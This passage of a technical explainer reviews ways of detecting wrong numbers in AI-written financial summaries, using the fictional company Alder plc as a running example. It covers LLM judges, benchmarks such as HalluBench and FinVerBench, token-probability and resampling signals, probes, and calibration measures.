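| Copied cell | Operating income, FY2025: 141.3 |
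| Company and measure | Alder plc, operating income |
| Period | FY2025 |
| Unit | $ million |
| Difference | The claim has $114.7 million; the source has $141.3 million |
| Verdict | Contradicted |

A program can then check almost all of this. It confirms that the copied cell exists, that its column heading matches the year in the claim, and that 114.7 and 141.3 differ by more than rounding allows. If the judge had copied the FY2024 cell and answered "supported", the program would reject the verdict because the years do not match. For a claim this simple, the judge is needed mainly to find the cell.

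For the gross margin, the second model should return the formula and its two inputs, and the program should do the division. The right verdict for the invented operating cash flow of $138 million is "not found". Without that option, the model would have to choose between "supported" and "contradicted", and the income statement justifies neither. As with a missing tag, the program should then search the rest of the source before treating the figure as invented.

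### Six detection methods on company filings

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared all five kinds of checker on the same questions, counting prompted judges and a judge fine-tuned for the task as separate methods. Its benchmark, HalluBench, contains 755 question-answer pairs drawn from the annual reports of 57 large US companies. Human validators judged 513 of the answers grounded and 242 hallucinated.

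The benchmark also tests how adding extracted facts to the source text affects a detector's judgments. A language model converted each page into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Procter & Gamble, guides on, 4% for fiscal 2024". Nobody corrected these facts by hand, and some had the wrong year, company or value. Each detector judged every answer twice, once from the text alone and once from the text with the facts.

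Kumar and colleagues report F1 for recognising grounded answers, which is a poor guide here. Because 68% of the answers are grounded, a program that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.81. A more informative measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four outcomes. If *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong figures that a detector flags and misses, and *FP* and *TN* the numbers of correct figures that it flags and accepts, then

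MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. It is the same whether grounded or ungrounded answers are treated as the positive class. The interval check on Alder's summary caught three of the four wrong figures and flagged one of the two correct ones. Its F1 was 75%, but its MCC was only (3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / √(4 × 4 × 2 × 2) = 0.25.

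| Detector | F1, text only | F1, with facts | MCC, text only | MCC, with facts | Fall in MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| HHEM, classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| Lynx, fine-tuned judge | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 | 51% |
| LettuceDetect, span detector | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
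| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |
| Stella embeddings | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 13% |
| DeBERTa-v3, entailment | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 34% |

On text alone, the judges and embeddings had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.86, which Kumar and colleagues describe as the highest performance. But accepting every answer would score 0.81. The embeddings barely beat that, and the entailment model, which called 98% of the answers grounded, only matched it. The two prompted judges were clearly the best by MCC, at about 0.5. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each detector's cut-off on the same 755 answers they used to score it.

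Adding the facts cut the MCC by between 44% and 84% for the judges, the classifier and the span detector. The Qwen judge changed its verdict on 113 answers, and 93 of those changes were for the worse. Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges rely on structured facts even when the text contradicts them.

The benchmark's design suggests another reason. The model that wrote the answers was given the extracted facts. If a fact contained the wrong year and the answer repeated it, showing a detector the same fact would make the wrong answer look supported. The detectors would then accept more hallucinations, and their F1 scores would move towards 0.81, the score for accepting everything. Nearly all the scores did move in that direction.

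The embedding results probably changed little because each score depends only on the line most similar to the answer. An added fact can alter that score only if it is closer to the answer than every line of the original text. This robustness is of limited value, since an MCC of 0.288 is still weak. It is safer to show the judge the original text and use extracted facts, such as those in Agand's ledger, only to find the right passage.

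### Whether the labels and the judge were fair

An answer counted as grounded only if both the text and the extracted fact behind the answer supported it. Suppose the page gives a revenue of $4.2 billion and the answer repeats it correctly, but the extracted fact has $4.2 million. Under the rules, validators had to reject the answer. A detector that sees only the text would correctly accept it but be marked wrong. The text-only scores therefore understate how well the detectors compare an answer with its source. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many labels depend on faulty facts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

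The rules about units have a similar effect. Validators rejected answers that left out "million" or "%" where the text had it, or added a unit the text did not state. A missing unit is a real fault, but a detector trained to find contradictions may not flag it. Only one person labelled each answer, and the nine validators were in-house AI researchers and engineers with some experience of finance.

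The highest-scoring judge, Qwen3-235B, was also not independent, because it had written the questions and answers. A Qwen model of the same size extracted the facts and helped select the pages, choosing those with at least one answer it rated poor. The judge might recognise its own phrasing or repeat its own mistakes, so Kumar and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. Its MCC on text alone was 0.493, close to Qwen's 0.505, which suggests that using the same model for both tasks probably explains little of the judges' lead over other methods.

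The instructions to the question writer also ruled out computation, so every answer should appear more or less directly in the source. The results therefore do not show how well any of the detectors would check a calculated figure, such as a growth rate or a margin. Some of the answers are also names rather than numbers.

### Training a small model on inserted errors

A large judge may cost too much to run on every figure. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, trained smaller models to find and correct errors in financial text. They started with answers from FinQA and TAT-QA that the source supported, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 insert errors of six types:

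- a wrong date or period;
- a wrong number;
- a wrong name, such as another company;
- a wrong relation, such as "decreased" for "increased";
- a statement that contradicts the source;
- a statement that the source cannot confirm.

In one example, bonds due in September 2018 became bonds due in August 2008. The models that inserted the errors had to mark each change so that a program could recover the original text and pair each damaged passage with its correction. The models occasionally marked a value as changed when it was the same, labeled an error with the wrong type, or altered text outside the marked words. A program corrected the first two faults and discarded passages with the third.

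Tan and colleagues fine-tuned four models, Phi-4, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on up to 36,000 of these examples. Each model reads the source and a passage, marks the wrong words with their error type, and writes a replacement. The table compares these models with two OpenAI models that received only a prompt. Recall is calculated from the published precision and F1.

| Model | Precision, wrong numbers | Recall, wrong numbers | F1, wrong numbers | F1, any error |
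|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 94.2% | 79% | 86.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 53% | 57.7% | 91.1% |
| o3, prompted | 37.2% | 87% | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned | 46.6% | 57% | 51.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 47% | 48.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 14.4% | 64% | 23.5% | 77.8% |

o3 found more of the wrong numbers than Phi-4 but scored far lower on them because its precision was low, meaning it also called many other things numerical errors. Some of these may have been correct text, and others may have been real errors that the test assigned to another type. The types overlap, since a wrong amount also contradicts the source. The last column avoids this problem by ignoring the type, and the gap there is about seven points. The weakness of that column is that flagging every passage would give an F1 of about 81% if the test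 had the same share of damaged passages as the training data, 67.5%.

The test errors also favour the fine-tuned models, because Tan and colleagues made the test and training errors with the same procedure and from the same two question sets. A fine-tuned model, unlike a prompted one, could learn from the training errors which kinds of words the error-inserting models tended to change and how they phrased unsupported sentences. The study does not include a test on errors that language models make on their own, which would show how much of the fine-tuned models' advantage remains.

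It's also unclear which OpenAI model the study used, because the paper describes o3 as another name for GPT-4o. They are different models, and both are old now.

Corrections gave a different result from detection. Tan and colleagues had three other models score how well the edited passages agreed with the source. Unedited passages scored between 40 and 44 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo gave Phi-4's edits 91.4 and o3's 91.0, but the other two scorers rated o3's edits higher, by 9.9 and 4.4 points. One of those two was o3-mini, whose scores may be biased towards a related model. GPT-4.1 mini's edits hardly improved the passages. A system that uses such a model should treat its replacement figure as a suggestion and check it in the same way as the original.

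### Judges with and without a program for the arithmetic

Guan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 in two ways. As a judge, it read the evidence and the answer and returned a verdict. In FinVerify, it only extracted the figures and quotations, then fixed rules repeated the calculation and gave the verdict. The table includes three of their five sets of answers. Some of the judge's counts are calculated from the published rates.

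| Answers | Wrong answers accepted: judge | Wrong answers accepted: FinVerify | Correct answers rejected: judge | Correct answers rejected: FinVerify | Left undecided by FinVerify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-step analyses by AI agents | 120 of 190 | 21 of 190 | 12 of 167 | 65 of 167 | 67 |
| Missing subtotals in filings | about 4 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 247 of 501 | 17 of 501 | 4 |
| FinanceBench | 10 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 22 of 45 | 6 of 45 | 17 |

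The judge accepted most of the wrong analyses but rejected about half of the correct subtotals. The evidence for the subtotal questions doesn't state the subtotal, so a judge that checks for a stated number may treat a correct sum as unsupported. On FinanceBench, the judge did little better than guessing, accepting 51% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones.

FinVerify did better on the subtotals and on FinanceBench, but its rules could consult filings and tables that the judge did not receive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calculation. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test with equal evidence and tools. They also designed the rules after studying the same 190 wrong analyses, so the result in the first row is probably too favourable.

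A calculator alone would have prevented very few of those 190 errors. A language model sorted them by cause, without human checking, and attributed only two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. In one case, redoing the calculation would have repeated the error because an agent had taken figures from the wrong table. It reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

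A stronger judge does not always solve the problem. Hall and colleagues tested judges on answers from several models, and their description suggests that each model judged its own. Their published rates imply that GPT-5.5 approved nine of its ten wrong answers on FinanceBench and 31 of about 32 on TAT-DQA. It accepted nearly every answer on both sets, right or wrong. Using a different model as judge is a sensible precaution, although these results do not prove that self-judging caused these errors.

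On the subtotal questions, GPT-5.5 did much better. Three of its 600 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted one of those. It rejected 43 correct answers, close to the 37 that Hall and colleagues' rule-based system rejected. A method that used Claude Haiku 4.5 with different retrieved passages rejected 234 of the same correct answers, so the choice of judge and the evidence it is given can matter as much as whether a program does the sums. Small judges can be useless. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 580 of its 600 answers to these questions, and 456 of those were wrong.

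Checking a whole set of accounts without tools is harder than checking one figure. In *FinVerBench*, Panda gave 14 models 105 sets of financial statements, 62 with one altered figure and 43 without errors. The prompt listed accounting relationships for the models to check step by step. Nine models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the error-free sets, and seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43.

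Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 the model had calculated a real difference but misinterpreted it, so poor arithmetic was not the main cause. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out other current assets. A calculator would not have prevented this false alarm, because the model's sum was correct.

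The prompt probably encouraged these false alarms by presenting incomplete sums as rules. Panda has published a version that tells models not to assume the visible lines are complete, but has not used it to compare the models. Better wording may not prevent false alarms in every model, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything with a general instruction and with worked examples. Asking about one claim and one cell avoids most of the problem, since the judge does not have to decide which lines should add up.

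One model, Claude Sonnet 4, found all 62 errors with no false alarms. Part of its success came from a flaw in the test. Raising $532 million by 0.5% had produced $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited the odd decimals as evidence. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, the model's recall fell to 79.0%, again with no false alarms. Anyone who tests a judge by inserting errors should therefore round the altered figures like those around them, and include enough correct text to measure false alarms. With no false alarms in 43 correct statements, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to 8.2%.

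## Reading the generating model's own confidence in a number

A confidence score can pick out doubtful figures before anyone opens the source. It can draw on the probabilities the model gave the figure's tokens, or on whether the model produces the same figure when it answers the question again. However, a figure from the wrong year can also score high, because the score measures only the model's confidence.

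### Token probabilities

Most figures take several tokens, so a detector needs a rule for combining their probabilities. For a figure with *n* tokens, the usual choices are:

- the product of the probabilities;
- their mean;
- their geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/*n*;
- the lowest of them.

In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.40 to "114", the start of the wrong operating income. Suppose it then gave 0.99 each to "." and "7". The table compares "114.7" with Alder's revenue, written as "1,284.6" in five tokens with a probability of 0.90 each.

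| Score | Wrong operating income, 114.7 | Correct revenue, 1,284.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The product is the probability of writing the figure, but it falls as the number of tokens grows. Ten tokens at 0.90 each would score 0.35, lower than the score for the wrong operating income. The two means avoid this problem, but they average the doubtful token with the near-certain ones, which makes it harder to detect. The minimum is the doubtful token's own probability, so the other tokens don't raise it.

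Averaging token probabilities over a whole sentence hides almost all of the difference between a wrong figure and a right one. If the sentence has 27 other tokens with an average probability of 0.95, its mean is 0.934 with the wrong operating income and 0.939 with the right one. The detector should therefore locate the figure's tokens and ignore the rest.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, averaged token probabilities over whole solutions to maths problems. Across eight models and four sets of problems, the average gap between this confidence and accuracy was 42 percentage points. The gap was almost the same on sets where the models got most answers right as on sets where they got most wrong, which suggests that the test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If so, the size of the gap depends on that mix, but the averages were clearly high for both right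 and wrong answers.

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*),

summed over the whole vocabulary and measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token has all the probability. With 0.55 on "141", 0.40 on "114" and 0.05 on one other token, it is 0.85 nats. The entropy is the same whichever token the program then picks, so it flags the right operating income as readily as the wrong one. The probability of the chosen token does distinguish them, but only as 0.55 against 0.40.

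A token's position within an error also affects how well confidence scores detect it. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) recomputed the token probabilities for answers by Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The answers came from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the unsupported words. Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported passage from supported text with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, no measure did much better than guessing.

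In Snel and Oh's study, the unsupported passages had a median length of six to eight tokens. An average over such a passage consists mostly of tokens with almost no signal, because each token depends on those before it, as ".7" does on "114". The signal also varied greatly from one answer to another. Their models are old, and the marked passages include many errors that are not numbers.

An error in a number can start after its first token. In Alder's "$96.4 billion", the digits are right and "billion" is wrong. If a model wrote revenue as "1,248.6", the error would start after the comma. A sensible rule is to use the lowest token confidence in the whole figure, including its sign and scale.

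Low probability can also reflect a harmless choice of format. After "Revenue rose to $1", a model might give 0.5 to a decimal point, leading to "$1.28 billion", and 0.5 to a comma, leading to "$1,284.6 million". The minimum token probability is then 0.5, even though both continuations give the same amount after rounding. Comparing complete answers avoids this problem because a program can normalise them first.

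### Answering the question again

A model that guesses a figure will often guess differently the next time. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023), which Guo and colleagues compared with FinGround, relies on this variation. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented as a hallucination detector in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that this grouping keeps paraphrases of one answer from being mistaken for uncertainty. Both methods miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

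The original method relies on an entailment model to decide which answers mean the same. Entailment models handle changed digits poorly, so for figures it is better to compare normalised values:

1. Turn the figure into a question that specifies the company, measure, period, unit and number of decimal places, but not the figure itself.
2. Ask the question several times, with the source attached and random sampling switched on.
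3. Convert each answer to a value and group the values that agree within rounding.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If *n*<sub>g</sub> of *N* answers fall in group *g*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*) ln(*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*).

Suppose a model gives ten answers for Alder's operating cash flow, which the income statement does not contain. It answers $138 million four times, $142 million three times, $125 million twice and $151 million once. The entropy is 1.28 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30 if all ten answers differed, so resampling exposes the guess. Now suppose the model reads operating income from the wrong year's column every time. All ten answers are $114.7 million and the entropy is 0, so resampling misses the error.

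Resampling would expose the error in operating income if the model gave substantial probability to the figures in both columns. With probabilities near 0.55 and 0.40, ten answers might split six to four, for an entropy of 0.67 nats.

Every answer needs the same unit and precision, because matching answers within rounding does not always sort them into separate groups. For example, "$0.1 billion" matches both $141.3 million and $114.7 million, but those two values don't match each other.

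Entropy also doesn't depend on the figure in the text under review. If all ten new answers were "not stated in the source", the entropy would be 0, but the summary's $138 million would have no support. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that consistent refusals to answer general-knowledge questions also had low entropy. The share of new answers that agree with the original figure is a simpler score that avoids this problem. It is 40% in the first case, where four of the ten answers were $138 million, and zero if the model refuses every time.

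More samples help only up to a point. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 59% of the time, and fifteen will 21% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer every time, more samples won't reveal the error.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives, with the same meaning, in all 15 random samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites that study's results for semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made self-consistent errors at least as often as smaller ones.

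### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can prompt the model for a figure and a confidence from 0 to 100. This stated confidence is easy to get, but it is also generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the spread of repeated answers.

A related method, P(True), gives the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

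P(True) = *p*("True") / (*p*("True") + *p*("False")).

For example, the model might read "Alder's operating income for FY2025 was $114.7 million" and give a probability of 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False". The score would be 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Some versions skip the division and use the probability of "True", which is 0.72 here.

Both methods make the model judge its own work, so a misreading that produced the figure can also produce a high score. That may partly explain why GPT-5.5 approved nearly every wrong answer in two of Hall and colleagues' tests.

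Words such as "probably" are also a sign of doubt. Ji and colleagues had a second model rate how uncertain each answer sounded, then compared the ratings with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of general-knowledge questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on a third, so assertive wording is weak evidence that repeated answers would agree.

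Combining the two measures usually helped, but often only slightly. On the set with the highest correlation, the AUROC for Llama was 0.79 with semantic entropy, 0.72 with wording and 0.80 with both. The better measure also depended on the model. On the third set, the AUROC for Llama was 0.71 with semantic entropy and 0.62 with wording, but for Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.53 with semantic entropy and 0.76 with wording. A team that changes its model should test both measures again.

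### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from them. The simplest kind calculates

*P*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Training requires examples of right and wrong figures from the same model.

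*Dissecting the Ledger* (Mirajkar, 2025), the most directly relevant study, looks for the source of arithmetic errors in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Mirajkar replaced activations one at a time and measured how much each replacement restored the probability of the correct answer. The largest effect was at layer 46, near the end of the model. A probe on that layer, trained on invented questions about revenue and cost, detected errors on invented questions about share prices with 98% accuracy.

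That result is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 XL is very poor at arithmetic, and the paper gives neither the number of test questions nor the share the model got wrong. If almost all the answers were wrong, a program that always predicted an error would also have high accuracy. Invented questions also tend to follow a few templates, so they are far more uniform than the text of a filing.

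The evidence that layer 46 causes the errors is also weak. The largest effect of a single replacement was 0.0073, less than one percentage point of probability, and its stability was checked on only five prompts. Switching the layer off cut the probability of a wrong answer from 5.2% to 1.0%, but the paper does not report how the probability of the right answer changed.

Ji and colleagues used a probe to avoid resampling. The probe used Llama's activations at the end of the question to predict semantic entropy before the model wrote an answer. Replacing measured entropy with predicted entropy lowered the AUROC of their combined detector from 0.80 to 0.74 on one set, from 0.66 to 0.57 on another, and from 0.76 to 0.75 on the third. Such a probe gives one score per question, so a summary with six numbers would need a separate question for each.

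### How the signals compare on numbers

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 21 methods on five models. One of its three test sets, GSM8K, contains school arithmetic problems with numerical answers. The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. The table gives the AUROC of eight methods on GSM8K. "Deg" measures how often two of the sampled answers disagree. If it simply compared values, it would give 0.70 for Alder's ten cash-flow answers and 0 for the ten identical operating incomes. BSDetector combines repeated answers with the model's assessment of its own answer.

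| Method | Qwen3-4B, immediate answer | Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Llama 3.2 1B, with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Deg | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
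| BSDetector | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

For immediate answers, most methods were close to guessing. The published scores imply that Qwen3-4B got only about 4% of these answers right, which left few correct answers to distinguish from the wrong ones. The two self-assessment methods in that column did slightly better, but their lead may mean nothing. They seem to have been tested on different answers, because far more of those were right.

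With reasoning, Qwen3-4B got about 83% right, and three of the four methods that compare repeated answers did much better than those based on a single answer. Llama 3.2 1B got only about 6% right even with reasoning, and no method did well on it. Repeated answers are therefore most informative when the model can usually solve the problem and its wrong answers vary.

Deg and a closely related method ranked first across all of Ou and colleagues' tests of immediate answers on the Qwen and Llama models, averaged over seven performance measures. On GSM8K with reasoning, however, two other methods had a higher AUROC, so the overall ranking is not a good guide to the best method for numbers.

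GSM8K has no source document, and each question contains every number the model needs, so answering it is more like recomputing a margin than finding the right line in a filing. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tests something closer to the second task. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, had GPT-4o extract fields such as amounts, dates and tax numbers from real invoices. GPT-4o got 26.6% of the 267 test fields wrong.

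| Score | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.744 |
| Classifier using token probabilities and entropy | 0.880 |
| Classifier using the text-recognition program's results | 0.896 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 |

The first three scores need no training. Their ranking by AUROC could be due to chance, because with only about 71 wrong fields each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. A cut-off of 0.5 accepted every field when applied to token probability or stated confidence, and nearly every field when applied to agreement. A better cut-off for agreement is hard to find because five answers allow only six possible scores.

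The classifiers were trained on another 1,072 fields with known answers, and this training seems to account for most of the improvement over token probability. The fourth score uses the same kind of information as the second, but its classifier also received the lowest probability, the spread of the probabilities, the entropy and the type of field. A team with a thousand checked figures from its own documents could train a similar classifier.

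One of Kumar's headline results cannot be right. Kumar reports that the full system was 99.1% accurate on the 80% of fields with the highest confidence scores. Only 73.4% of all fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking would give about 92% accuracy on that 80%. The 99.1% may apply to a smaller group of high-scoring fields, as the abstract suggests.

### What hidden reasoning does to the signals

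Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and commercial providers often hide it. The probabilities of the visible answer are then misleading, because the model may have resolved its doubt within the hidden text. If *c* stands for one possible chain of reasoning, the chance of an answer *a* is

*P*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × *P*(*a* | *c*),

summed over all the chains. Suppose 60% of the chains choose Alder's FY2025 column, 40% choose FY2024, and each then leads to its operating income with a probability of 0.99. An interface that returns probabilities only for the answer will show 0.99 for both the right figure and the wrong one. The 40% chance of choosing the wrong column appears only if the model starts again and writes a new chain.

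Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on and off, so both versions had identical parameters. The experiment covered 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with eight answers to each. It measured how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem coincided. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*<sub>a</sub> of them give the value *a*, this rate is

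*C* = Σ *n*<sub>a</sub>(*n*<sub>a</sub> − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For Alder's ten invented cash flows, it is 20/90, or 0.22. For ten identical wrong operating incomes, it is 1.

Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, and the remaining errors might have been on harder problems. But on problems where both versions made at least two errors, the rate was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

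Agreement was still a good signal. On MATH-500, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. On the other four sets together, it was 0.87 and 0.81. These results are compatible with the large gains from reasoning that Ou and colleagues found, because their models could solve hardly any problems with an immediate answer, while Althoubi's non-reasoning models solved between 84% and 90% of MATH-500 with a single answer.

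Signals from the answer's own tokens were much less stable. Within one model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the set of problems. Entropy over the eight answers was more reliable, with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model tested. These averages are higher than the 0.73 for semantic entropy on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. Grouping answers by exact value may be one reason, although the models and problems also differed.

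Althoubi also reports that, for the smaller Qwen3 model, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer without reasoning but an error with reasoning. The evidence for this reversal is the weight that token probability received in a formula with five other signals. Such a weight can become negative because the signals overlap, so it does not prove that a high probability on its own would point to an error. It is safer for a team to test the same model with the same reasoning setting before treating a high answer probability as reassuring.

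Output length was a strong signal of error on mathematics, because models tended to write more on problems they got wrong. On MATH-500, its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 for the eight models in the study, but it lost more accuracy than almost any other signal on new sets of problems. Length may help detect an error in a calculated ratio, but there is little reason to expect it to reveal a figure copied from the wrong row.

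### Which signals an interface provides

A user who reaches a model through a commercial interface can use only the signals that the provider returns.

| Signal | What the interface must return | Extra requests per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | none |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives as well | none |
| Resampling | Text | one for each new answer |
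| Stated confidence | Text | none or one |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | one |
| Probe | Internal activations | none after training |

Resampling and stated confidence work with any chatbot, but token probabilities are available only from some providers and models. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that many proprietary models do not supply them. Kumar obtained them from GPT-4o, along with the five most likely tokens at each position, which is enough to estimate the entropy. Ou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 through its interface and reported results only for seven methods that work from text alone. Probes generally require a model whose parameters the user can download.

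Settings also need testing. Althoubi describes how another researcher, Bahuguna, tried to switch off a hosted model's reasoning. The provider accepted the instruction but ignored it, and the output was the same either way. A short trial with the exact model and settings will show whether the interface returns probabilities for a figure's tokens and whether repeated requests produce new answers. If the provider reuses stored replies, ten identical answers don't show that the model is confident in the figure.

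When the generating model returns only text, other models can supply probabilities. Li and colleagues had two downloadable models from the same family read a finished solution and predict each next token. They counted the tokens where the two models' predictions differed sharply, and solutions with more of them were less often correct. The researchers tested the method only on mathematics. To check a summary, the two models would also have to read the source, and both could still misread the same table.

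### Errors that leave the model confident

Confidence tracks error best when the model lacks the information and has to guess, as with Alder's cash flow, or when it gives two candidates similar probability. It fails when the model produces the same wrong figure every time. This can happen because of memorisation, as with the amounts that Li and Liu's models inserted into unrelated summaries, or because a table's layout leads the model to the wrong column.

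A third cause is a faulty source. A model can copy a misprint with near certainty and repeat it in every sample, so no signal from the model would reveal the error. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verifying the evidence as the main method for work with financial documents. According to the survey, confidence estimates may flag unreliable cases but cannot establish that the evidence is valid.

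Kumar explains that a model can also copy badly recognised text from a scanned document with high probability, because the probability measures how well each token fits what the model has read, not whether the page was legible. For scans, the text-recognition program's confidence is a useful extra signal. In the invoice test, the classifier that used that program's results scored slightly higher than the one that used token probabilities, but the difference was too small to rank them.

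Asking for the same information in a different way can reveal errors that repeating the question misses. Kumar's system first asks the model for the value of each field, which pushes the model to fill in an answer even if the document has none. It then asks the model to list the values it finds in the document. Adding the second request raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, a small gain on a small test.

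The idea is easy to apply to Alder with two requests, one for operating cash flow and operating income in FY2025 and one for every line of the statement with its year and amount. The first may return $138 million and $114.7 million. The second should contain no cash flow and give $114.7 million under FY2024, so a program that compares the two responses would flag both figures. The comparison would miss the operating income error if the model also swapped the columns in the full list, but a program can check that list against the table cell by cell.

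## Calibrating the scores and deciding which figures to review

A confidence score can rank figures by how doubtful they are, but to decide where to stop checking, an editor also has to know how often figures with a given score are wrong.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is well calibrated if 90% of the figures that it scores at 90% are right. For numbers, "right" includes a tolerance. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, write the condition as

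*P*(|*ŷ* − *y*| ≤ *ε* | confidence = *q*) = *q*,

where *ŷ* is the model's number, *y* is the true one and *ε* is the tolerance. A financial figure must also match the source under its full key.

Testing calibration requires figures that someone has already checked. Suppose a team has checked 100 figures, and the detector gave each figure one of three scores.

| Confidence | Figures | Right | Share right | Gap |
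|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots how often the detector is right against its confidence. If the detector is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. These three points lie below it, so the detector is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of figures in each group. If group *k* has *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *n* figures, a share right of *a*<sub>k</sub> and a mean confidence of *c*<sub>k</sub>, then

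ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *n*) |*a*<sub>k</sub> − *c*<sub>k</sub>|.

In this example, the weighted average gap is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075. Real scores take many values, so the program has to sort them into groups, and wide groups can hide errors. If half of a group scores 0.6 and is right 80% of the time, and the other half scores 0.8 and is right 60% of the time, the group's average score and accuracy are both 0.7, so its gap is zero.

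The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each figure's confidence *c*<sub>i</sub> and its outcome *o*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the figure is right and 0 if it is wrong:

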